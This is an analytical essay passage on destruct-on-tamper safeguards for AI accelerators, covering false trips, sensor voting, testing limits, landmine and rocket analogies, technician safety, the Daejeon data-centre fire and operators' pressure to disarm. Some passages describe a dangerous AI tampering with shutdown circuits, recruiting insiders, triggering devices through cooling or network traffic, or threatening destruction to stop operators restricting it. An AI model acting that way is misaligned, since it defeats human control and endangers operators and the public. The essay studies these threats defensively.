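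## Whether it fires when it should, and only then

The estimate that a destruct-on-tamper safeguard would stop a dangerous system in about 15% of cases assumed that the device fires 99% of the time when something disturbs the shutdown circuit. The 99% figure was invented, and the estimate left out false trips, in which the device fires without any tampering. Designers have to keep both false trips and missed tampering rare, but the simplest way to reduce one usually increases the other.

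### Choosing the threshold

In the supervised loop described earlier, an intact cable carries 4 mA, and a monitor treats any current outside a set range as tampering. Suppose electrical noise scatters the readings around 4 mA in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mA. Someone disables the stop button by substituting another resistor for the one in its housing, but the new resistor has slightly the wrong value and the average current rises to 4.5 mA. If the monitor takes one reading a second and fires on any reading outside the range, the width of the range has these effects:

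| Range treated as normal | False trips per year | Chance that one reading misses the wrong resistor |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 to 4.3 mA | About 85,000 | 2% |
| 3.6 to 4.4 mA | About 2,000 | 16% |
| 3.5 to 4.5 mA | About 18 | 50% |
| 3.4 to 4.6 mA | One in 16 years | 84% |

Averaging several readings makes it easier to choose a range. The mean of 100 readings varies only a tenth as much as a single reading, so a monitor that used the mean could set a range of 3.9 to 4.1 mA and almost never miss tampering or fire without it. But collecting 100 readings takes 100 times as long, which gives a tamperer more time to reach the logic before the monitor responds.

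Averaging also can't remove an error that shifts every reading the same way. If the supply voltage drifts up by 5%, the mean rises to 4.2 mA and stays there, and the device fires. Someone who measures the loop and then fits a resistor of exactly the right value leaves the current unchanged, so no threshold would detect the substitution.

### A hundred thousand devices

A false-trip rate that looks harmless on one accelerator adds up across a data centre. Suppose each device has one false trip per 1,000 device-years. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators, each with its own device, then has

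100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100

false trips a year. If each trip destroys one chip, the owner loses 100 chips. That is small beside ordinary breakdowns, which would take out 2,000 chips a year at the 2% failure rate assumed earlier. If each trip destroys a 72-chip rack, the owner loses 7,200 chips, or about 7% of the fleet. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the annual loss is $3 million in the first case and $216 million in the second.

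The loss is larger because any one of 72 devices can destroy the whole rack. If each rack had a single device with the same false-trip rate, the fleet would have about 1,400 devices and 1.4 false trips a year, and the owner would again lose about 100 chips. The independent sensors that Petrie and Aarne suggest are therefore expensive when the response destroys everything in the enclosure.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts could disrupt operations in a cluster of thousands of chips by interrupting training. They think chip designers and users will adopt such mechanisms only if there is evidence that the mechanisms are highly reliable. The warning applies even when the response to an alert is reversible. A training run that used the whole fleet for three months would have about 25 false alerts, roughly one every three or four days.

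False trips on this scale would outnumber genuine ones. If there were 100 false trips a year and someone tampered with one device, which fired as intended, only one of the 101 trips would be genuine.

### Three sensors and a vote

Designers can reduce both errors by giving the device three separate sensing channels and letting it fire only when at least two report tampering. If each channel has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

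3e²(1 − e) + e³.

The first term covers the three possible pairs of wrong channels, and the second covers all three being wrong. If e is 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, more than 30 times lower than for a single channel.

The same formula applies to both errors. For false trips, e is the chance that a channel reports tampering when there is none. For failures on demand, it is the chance that a channel reports nothing while someone is tampering. Changing the number of votes needed reduces one error at the expense of the other, as the first two columns of figures show:

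| Channels that must report tampering | False trips, independent errors | Failures on demand, independent errors | False trips, 5% of errors shared | Failures on demand, 5% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 0.0001% | 2.9% | 0.05% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

The last two columns assume that 5% of errors strike all the channels together. A failing power supply, a hot room or a bug in software that all three channels run could have this effect. The shared errors then have a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and each channel has a 0.0095 chance of an error of its own. For two-out-of-three voting, the total is

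0.0005 + 3(0.0095)²(1 − 0.0095) + (0.0095)³ ≈ 0.0008.

Shared errors account for nearly two-thirds of the total. Adding more channels of the same kind can't bring it below 0.0005, but using different kinds of sensor might.

Voting helps less against a deliberate attack. Someone who can fool one channel will probably fool two identical ones in the same way, so a much larger share of the failures on demand will affect all three. If that share is 50%, the probability that at least two channels miss the tampering is about 0.005, compared with 0.01 for a single channel. A saboteur who wants the device to fire would also try to trigger several channels at once.

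The vote covers only sensing. If all three channels lead to one capacitor and it has failed, the device doesn't fire even when the vote is unanimous.

### Why nobody can test the finished device

A destructive device can pass a complete test only by destroying itself and the machine it protects, whereas a factory can test an emergency stop every week by pressing the button. Staff can still send a simulated tamper signal to the device's logic, measure the charge in the capacitor, or discharge the capacitor into a dummy load. These tests show that the parts work, but not that the installed device would ruin the chip beneath it.

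The manufacturer therefore has to destroy a sample of devices to estimate how often the rest would fail. If each device has a probability q of failing, the chance that n devices all work is (1 − q)ⁿ. If all n do work, setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, or about 3/n for a large sample. Showing that fewer than 1% of devices fail takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. At $30,000 per accelerator, 3,000 tests would destroy $90 million worth of chips, although the manufacturer could save money by using chips that had failed quality control.

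O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not extensively tested existing tamper protection on the high-performance chips used for AI training, and that such testing may be hard without the chip designers' help. They suggest starting with reprogrammable chips (FPGAs). Tests on FPGAs would be useful for developing sensors, but a response that destroys an FPGA might not destroy a large accelerator with a different package and cooling system.

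False trips are easier to study. An operator can install the sensors and logic with the destructive part disconnected, and record each time the device would have fired. The same arithmetic applies, so 3,000 device-years without a false trip would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one per 1,000 device-years. With 36,000 devices, this would take a month, but that is too short to learn how the devices behave as their batteries age or when the building's cooling fails in summer.

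Neither calculation covers an intelligent opponent. A device might detect all of 3,000 cut cables and still miss a method of tampering that its designers hadn't thought of. To find such methods, the manufacturer needs people to try to defeat the device, but if they don't succeed, that result can't be converted into a failure rate.

### The landmine tests

Some American landmines have a timer that explodes them between four hours and 15 days after they are laid, so that they don't kill civilians after the fighting has moved on. The US government's *Landmine Policy White Paper* (2004) reports tests of more than 67,000 of these mines without a single failure of the self-destruct mechanism. The tests included shock, vibration, extremes of humidity and temperature, and exposure to salt and sulphuric acid. Every mine also has its electronics tested non-destructively before the military accepts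 it.

The white paper calls the failure rate "statistically too low to measure". The tests do set a limit, however. With no failures in 67,000 trials, the 95% upper bound is

3 / 67,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 4.5 failures in 100,000. This bound applies only to those mines under those test conditions. It also concerns a timer, which has to do the same thing in every mine, whereas a tamper sensor has to distinguish an attack from everything else that can happen to a server.

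Evidence from the Gulf War suggests that self-destructing mines may have failed far more often in use than the US military claimed. In 2002 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, compared the military's claims with what a contractor had found while clearing one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait. The Department of Defense said that one mine in 10,000 failed to self-destruct. US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines, so about 12 should have remained across all the battlefields, but the contractor reported 1,977 in its sector alone.

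The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable. The contractor had listed 746 unexploded RAAM mines, although US forces had fired only 432. GAO replied that the department had offered no alternative data, and that the department's own manager for mines had visited the clearance work and judged the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

The disagreement doesn't depend entirely on the RAAM mines. Almost all the mines used were air-dropped Gators. The military recorded using 116,770 of them, and the contractor reported 1,046 unexploded. Even if there were none elsewhere, this is a failure rate of 0.9%, about 90 times the official figure. The contractor may also have misidentified some Gators, and US forces may have used more mines than they recorded, so these figures are too uncertain to establish a failure rate. But they are a good reason not to apply the proving-ground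 result to a battlefield.

The two sets of figures may also measure different things. The white paper's claim covers only "activated" mines, so it doesn't count a mine that failed to arm when it landed. Similarly, a device with an excellent record when armed would leave an accelerator unprotected if a technician forgot to rearm the device after maintenance.

GAO found signs of both kinds of error in the military's documents. According to a 1998 Army manual, about 0.5% of mines fail an automatic circuit check as they arm, and explode immediately. If destruct devices fired at that rate when first armed, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose 500 on its first day. Between 2% and 5% of mines fail to self-destruct. In one test of a mine system called Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Six exploded early, one exploded late, and 25 did not explode, although only one of these was still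 dangerous.

Test conditions can also make a device look worse than it is. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) mentions rockets that had a 23% dud rate when testers cooled them to −25 °F (about −32 °C). The Army had not retested them at temperatures like those in the Gulf War. A test of a tamper response should reproduce the heat and vibration of a working data centre.

Self-destructing mines have a backup that a destruct-on-tamper safeguard can't easily copy. Their batteries run down within about three months, after which they can't explode as designed. A later Department of Defense policy still relied on this, requiring mines to deactivate themselves after "a self-destruct failure". A destruct-on-tamper safeguard with a dead battery, however, could no longer respond to tampering.

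### Rockets that do not break up

Rockets have a closer equivalent to an automatic destruct device, called a flight termination system. It uses explosives to tear open a rocket's tanks if the rocket leaves its permitted path, so that it can't come down intact on a town. Traditionally an officer on the ground sent the command, but computers on some newer rockets do it automatically. In a 2023 *Aerospace America* article by Jonathan O'Callaghan, a NASA official said that a person might need three to five seconds to decide, and an automatic system only milliseconds.

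SpaceX's Starship used an automatic destruct system on its first full flight, on 20 April 2023. The rocket left its expected path and the system issued a destruct command, but Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay", according to the letter closing the investigation by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2023). The letter doesn't give the length of the delay, but O'Callaghan puts it at about 40 seconds, during which the rocket tumbled in one piece before the atmosphere tore it apart. The rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico, and the debris hurt nobody.

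SpaceX said in a statement reprinted by Tesla Oracle that all the detonators had fired as expected. The sensing and the decision to fire had therefore worked too. But Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the explosives had taken too long to rupture the tanks and that the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord. Testing the electronics alone would not have revealed this. Similarly, a capacitor might discharge into an accelerator as planned but leave the chip working if the designers had underestimated how much energy the chip could withstand.

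SpaceX's investigation led to 63 corrective actions. The FAA says these include more analysis and testing of safety-critical systems, such as the automatic termination system. SpaceX said it had enhanced and requalified that system.

On Starship's second flight, in November 2023, fires cut communication between two of the spacecraft's computers and all six engines shut down. A letter from the FAA (2024) says the termination system then triggered "per flight safety rules". The spacecraft was about 150 kilometres up at the time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Closes Starship OFT-2 Mishap Investigation* (2024). Associated Press' *SpaceX's latest Starship test flight ends with another explosion* (2025) reports that the system also "kicked in as planned" on a flight in January 2025.

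These later activations are encouraging, but there are only two. Even if both count as complete successes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 78%, because a system that failed 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twice in a row. Confidence in the new design has to come mainly from analysis and ground tests.

Rockets also provide an example of a false trip. In May 2017, a safety officer destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes after launch because the ground had lost contact with it. O'Callaghan reports that Rocket Lab traced the loss of contact to a programming error in equipment on the ground. A destruct device that treats a missing heartbeat as tampering could similarly destroy an AI system that no one had tampered with.

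In another case, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course just after launch in 1996 and crashed near a village. It had a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China had decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. An automatic system would have fired regardless of the buildings, unless its programmers had allowed for them.

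Rocket operators can accept an automatic destructive response more easily than data-centre operators can, because their device is armed only briefly. At one false trip per 1,000 device-years, the chance of a false trip is about one in 50 million for a ten-minute flight and about one in 200 for an accelerator in service for five years. A rocket that has lost control is also usually beyond recovery, so destroying it adds little to the loss, whereas an accelerator that has set off a false alarm is usually in working order.

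### When destruction is worth its cost

The earlier comparison of destroying equipment with only taking it offline took as given the chance that an alarm was genuine. For a whole fleet, that chance follows from the two kinds of error. Let

- a be the number of times a year that a dangerous system, or someone acting for it, tampers with a shutdown circuit,
- m the chance that the device misses the tampering,
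- b the number of false trips a year,
- r the chance that people would wrongly restore a dangerous system if the safeguard had only disabled it,
- H the harm the restored system would do, and
- C the added cost of destroying equipment instead of disabling it, including any injuries from accidental firing.

Destruction is the better response only if

a(1 − m) × r × H > [a(1 − m) + b] × C.

The left side is the harm that destruction prevents in an average year, and the right side is the added cost of all trips, both true and false.

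Suppose, using invented inputs, that a dangerous system tampers with a circuit somewhere in the fleet once a century, so a is 0.01. The device misses 10% of attempts, and the chance of a wrongful restart is 5%. There are 100 false trips a year, and each destroys a rack of 72 accelerators worth $2.16 million, with no injuries. The left side is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.05 × H, or 0.00045H, and the right side is about $216 million, so destruction is worthwhile only if a wrongful restart would do more than $480 billion in harm.

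Almost all of the cost comes from false trips. If better sensors cut them from 100 a year to one, the harm has to exceed only about $4.8 billion for the safeguard to be worth its cost. Cutting missed attempts from 10% to 1% still leaves that threshold at about $436 billion. With these inputs, a designer should prioritize preventing false trips, even though a missed attempt is far worse than a single false trip.

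The formula assumes that destroying and disabling fail equally often, but Starship's first flight gives some reason to doubt this. In the example, a disabling safeguard misses 10% of attempts, and the system gets restarted in 5% of the remaining 90%, so there is a 14.5% chance that the dangerous system keeps running or gets restarted. A destructive device that failed in more than 14.5% of attempts would be the worse choice even if it cost nothing. A designer can avoid this problem by making the safeguard disable the machine first and then destroy it, as long as a charge too weak to ruin the chip doesn't damage the lock.

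## Who is put at risk

Technicians are the people most likely to be near a destruct-on-tamper safeguard when it fires. They replace failed accelerators, move racks, change batteries and inspect cables. Much of this work produces sensor readings like those from tampering, because it involves opening covers, unplugging power and disturbing wires.

Repairs are also far more common than attacks. In the earlier example, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators has about 2,000 breakdowns a year, and a dangerous system tampers with a shutdown circuit once a century. Technicians would therefore make 200,000 repairs for every real attempt. Even if only one repair in 10,000 set off the device by mistake, there would be 20 accidental firings for every real attempt. These accidents would happen while somebody was working on the machine, unlike false trips from electrical noise, which can happen when the room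 is empty.

The danger to that person depends on how the safeguard responds. Erasing a key or blowing a fuse inside a chip injures nobody. The crowbar circuit described earlier carries 1,200 amps at 12 volts, which produces 14.4 kilowatts of heat, mostly in the supply and wiring, until a breaker trips. Twelve volts is too low for a dangerous shock, but that much current through a dropped spanner or a metal watch strap could cause serious burns. Capacitors can hold their charge after the power is off. Nanothermite and acid are dangerous to anyone who has the cabinet open.

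The fire or flooding in Guillotine's immolation level would endanger everyone in the building. Water can carry current from live equipment, and burning electronics give off toxic smoke. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, notes that failing battery cells emit hydrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrogen fluoride, which can quickly build up in confined underground spaces.

### Deaths from carbon dioxide systems

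There are no accident records for destruct devices in AI data centres. The closest measured evidence comes from fire-suppression systems that flood a room with carbon dioxide, including some in computer rooms. Like a destruct device, such a system may sit idle for years and can kill the people who work beside it. The carbon dioxide must reach a concentration of at least 34% to put out a fire, and a person can lose consciousness and die within a minute at concentrations above 17%.

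*Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a review of accidents that the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 2000, found 51 incidents from 1975 to the late 1990s, with 72 deaths and 145 injuries. Adding older records brings the totals to 62 incidents, 119 deaths and 152 injuries.

EPA concludes that most of the reported incidents happened during maintenance on or around the system, but its table of causes lists just under half, 17 of 35, with four more during testing or training. An earlier count by Skaggs, in *Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (1998), attributed 26 of 37 incidents (70%) to maintenance.

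Many of the victims were not working on the fire-suppression system. On one US Navy ship, a worker repairing an overhead light slipped and stepped on the valve that released the gas. At a government laboratory in Idaho, the gas escaped during routine maintenance on electrical breakers, which would be part of the shutdown circuit in an AI data centre. On the USS Sumter, however, the sailors were servicing the system itself and had skipped three of the four preliminary steps on their instruction card.

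The review can't show how often a discharge hurts someone, because EPA left out discharges that caused no injuries. One aluminium company had about 600 discharges a year, so most are probably harmless. The records are also incomplete.

Germany's experience suggests that strict rules help. Many German systems release the gas automatically, even in occupied rooms, yet EPA found only one German accident that did not involve a fire. Only certified specialists may install the systems there, an independent body approves each one, and European insurers require an expert inspection at least once a year.

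### Locking out a device that must stay armed

Maintenance workers normally protect themselves with a lockout. Before reaching into a machine, they cut its power, drain any stored energy and padlock the switch so that nobody can start the machine while they are inside.

The US standard for carbon dioxide systems similarly requires a lockout to prevent "accidental or deliberate discharge" when people unfamiliar with the system are in the protected space. The lockout can be as simple as a hand-operated valve that blocks the gas. The EPA reports that the standard's 2000 edition would also require everyone to leave before any testing or maintenance.

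A lockout disables the safeguard so that technicians can work on it safely. However, a thief with a stolen key or an employee whom an AI has persuaded to help can use the same lockout to tamper with the system. Without a lockout, every repair is dangerous.

Warning people nearby creates a similar conflict. On US passenger ships, carbon dioxide systems holding more than 300 pounds of gas must sound an alarm at least 20 seconds before releasing it. Petrie and Aarne want a tamper sensor to respond in about a millisecond, because a tamperer could use a 20-second delay to disconnect the capacitor.

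A designer can avoid much of this conflict by splitting the response into two stages. The device could erase the encryption keys at once, which endangers nobody, then sound an alarm and wait before damaging the hardware. For planned repairs, the interlock described earlier would let staff disarm the device only after the accelerators had lost power. They could then drain the capacitor and padlock it. A thief with the right key could still take undamaged chips, but could not read the weights if the device had erased the encryption keys when the power went off.

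A delay protects people only if they all get out. IMCA's *US Coast Guard Safety Alert 07/17* describes a test on a ship whose engineers thought they had accounted for everyone in the engine room. They had missed a Coast Guard inspector, who was found in time.

Some landmines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tries to move or disarm it. Here the designer intends to harm the handler. But the device reacts the same way to an enemy soldier trying to lift the mine and to someone clearing it after the war, because both make the same movements.

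A recycler who opens a scrapped server may not know that it contains a charged capacitor or a layer of nanothermite. International law addresses a similar danger in a 1996 protocol on mines, which prohibits the use of self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling devices can still work after the mine has deactivated. A data centre would need a similar rule for old equipment.

### The Daejeon fire

The sudden loss of a data centre also affects people far from it. One example is the fire of 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service, the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. The fire was an accident, and the building had no destruct device.

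Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement, because a fire at another data centre in 2022 had shown the danger of keeping batteries near servers. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that South Korea's state auditors found the workers had dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power. The Asia Business Daily's *It seemed there was no preparation for the possibility of a fire* describes security footage of the workers rushing out after the first sparks, about a minute before a larger explosion. The Korea Times (2025) reported that about 100 people got out safely and one worker had minor burns.

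The fire gutted one server room, but all 709 government systems in the building stopped. The official count comes from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) for rebuilding the government's computer infrastructure. Early reports gave 647. Staff had restored 693 systems by 14 November and the rest by 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

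The fire directly damaged only 96 systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. One was G-Drive, where 125,000 officials stored their work online. It had no backup, and about 858 terabytes of data were permanently lost, although the interior ministry believed that final reports survived in another system.

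The shutdown disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and government purchasing. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* reports that it also restricted access to the website for booking cremations.

The data centre put its losses at 59.7 billion won at market value, or 107 billion won at replacement cost. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), a study for the auditors estimated the total damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million at the newspaper's exchange rate.

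The total damage was therefore about 3.3 times the replacement cost. The earlier comparison of destroying a site with taking it offline included only $100 million of equipment, which made destruction worthwhile if a restart would do more than $200 billion in harm. Multiplying the cost by 3.3 raises that threshold to about $660 billion. This figure is somewhat too high, because taking a site offline also interrupts its services, although staff can usually restore them much sooner.

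Better preparation would have made the loss less harmful. The auditors found that the centre had not set target times for restoring systems based on their importance. Staff began with the most heavily damaged rooms, and 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

For 2026, the AI strategy committee planned to spend 212 billion won on giving 13 systems a second site running at the same time, and 94 billion won on copying only the data of another 121 systems. That is about 16 billion won per system for a running duplicate and 0.8 billion for a data copy, although the systems differ in size.

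An AI company could protect its customers from an accidental destruction by running its models at several sites, but the surviving copies would defeat the safeguard. A destruct device is most useful at a site that holds the only copy, which is also where an accidental firing would harm users most.

A security rule also made the Daejeon centre less safe. Five months before the fire, an official refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, the centre asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. A destruct device would make such decisions harder, because firefighters may need to cut power and force open cabinets, and its sensors would register both as tampering.

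### Setting it off on purpose

If a data centre burns down when someone cuts a cable, anyone who can reach that cable, not just a rival state, could destroy the building with wire cutters instead of explosives.

An insider could set off the safeguard deliberately and make it look like an accident, for example by loosening a connector during a repair so that it fails days later. If repair mistakes sometimes set off the safeguard too, investigators might never suspect the insider.

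An AI system that can't physically cut a wire may still control the conditions that a sensor measures. If a destruct device responded to abnormal temperatures, as some hardware security modules do, a system with access to the building's cooling controls could trigger it by letting the room overheat. If the device fired when a heartbeat signal was missing, the system could flood the network with traffic until the signal didn't get through.

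The threat alone may be enough to extract a payment. Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn $100 million worth of equipment, and the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that he will do it. The owner's expected loss is $10 million, so paying any smaller sum may seem worthwhile if it ends the threat.

An AI system could make the same threat to stop its operators from restricting it. The threat would be hard to believe if the system valued its own hardware and had nowhere else to run. It would be more believable from a system with a copy elsewhere, or from one that expected its operators to shut it down permanently anyway. The safeguard is also least able to deter these systems.

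### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia, the main manufacturer of AI accelerators, published a general case against building off-switches into chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and create a single point of failure. The company points out that its chips are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so an attacker who took over a shared off-switch could do harm far beyond AI.

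A historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system, and the government's backdoor undermined users' confidence in it.

The single point of failure that Nvidia warns about is a real problem, even though the company has a commercial interest in customers' trust. It most directly affects a remote switch that uses the same command or key for every chip, because an attacker who stole that key could disable chips all over the world at once.

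If a destruct-on-tamper safeguard has only a local trigger, no network command can fire it. An attacker would have to reach each enclosure separately, and cutting one wire would destroy one rack instead of a whole fleet. Nvidia objects mainly to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but the owner would know about this device. The trigger is no longer local, however, if the device also fires when a signal from a central server stops, because blocking the server would then set off every device that depends on it.

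Where people can command the destruction, designers can require several of them to agree, as Guillotine does. A simpler version of this rule applies on ships, where the US Coast Guard requires two separate controls for most carbon dioxide systems, so that pulling one by mistake releases nothing. Neither rule limits an automatic sensor, because an attacker can trigger it by disturbing the wire, without anyone's approval.

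Local triggers and voting address much of the objection to remote control, but they do not stop an attacker at the site. Nvidia also argues for defence in depth, so that no single weakness can shut down a system. Supporters of a destructive last layer use the same principle to argue that no single weakness should keep a dangerous system running. A device with the same flaw in every copy would meet neither requirement.

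### Pressure to disarm

Operators who fear these costs may switch the safeguard off. Based on the earlier figures for false trips, a $2.16 million rack with 72 separate devices has an expected loss of about $155,000 a year while the devices are armed. If a technician bypasses them for a repair and never reconnects them, the operator avoids that loss immediately, but other people would bear most of the harm from a dangerous system.

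Operators have held back a safeguard before because they feared it would kill people. Skaggs notes that her figures leave out people who died in fires because somebody knew the carbon dioxide would kill them and deliberately did not release it. A guard who believes colleagues are still in the building may likewise refuse to fire a destruct device, or may disable an automatic one.

People can also stop paying attention to a safeguard without deciding to disarm it. The agency that runs the Daejeon centre had a network failure in November 2023 that affected 189 government systems. Auditors found that its main control room routinely kept the alert window closed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage*. A warning appeared at 1:42 a.m., but the control room did not learn of the problem until 8:40. The failure should have taken less than two hours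 to fix but lasted two days. The case shows that staff at an important site can leave a warning system unused for convenience. It is not evidence that fear of false alarms made them close the window, because the auditors blamed complacency.

An operator can also weaken the safeguard while leaving it armed. In the supervised loop, slightly widening the range of currents treated as normal can almost eliminate false trips, but it also makes the device more likely to miss a substituted resistor. A manager who has just lost a rack would notice the drop in false trips within months, but might never notice that the device had become worse at detecting tampering.

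The interlock that keeps accelerators off while the device is disarmed would give operators a reason to rearm it quickly, but it would not stop them from widening the range. An outside inspector would therefore have to check the sensor settings as well as whether the device was armed.
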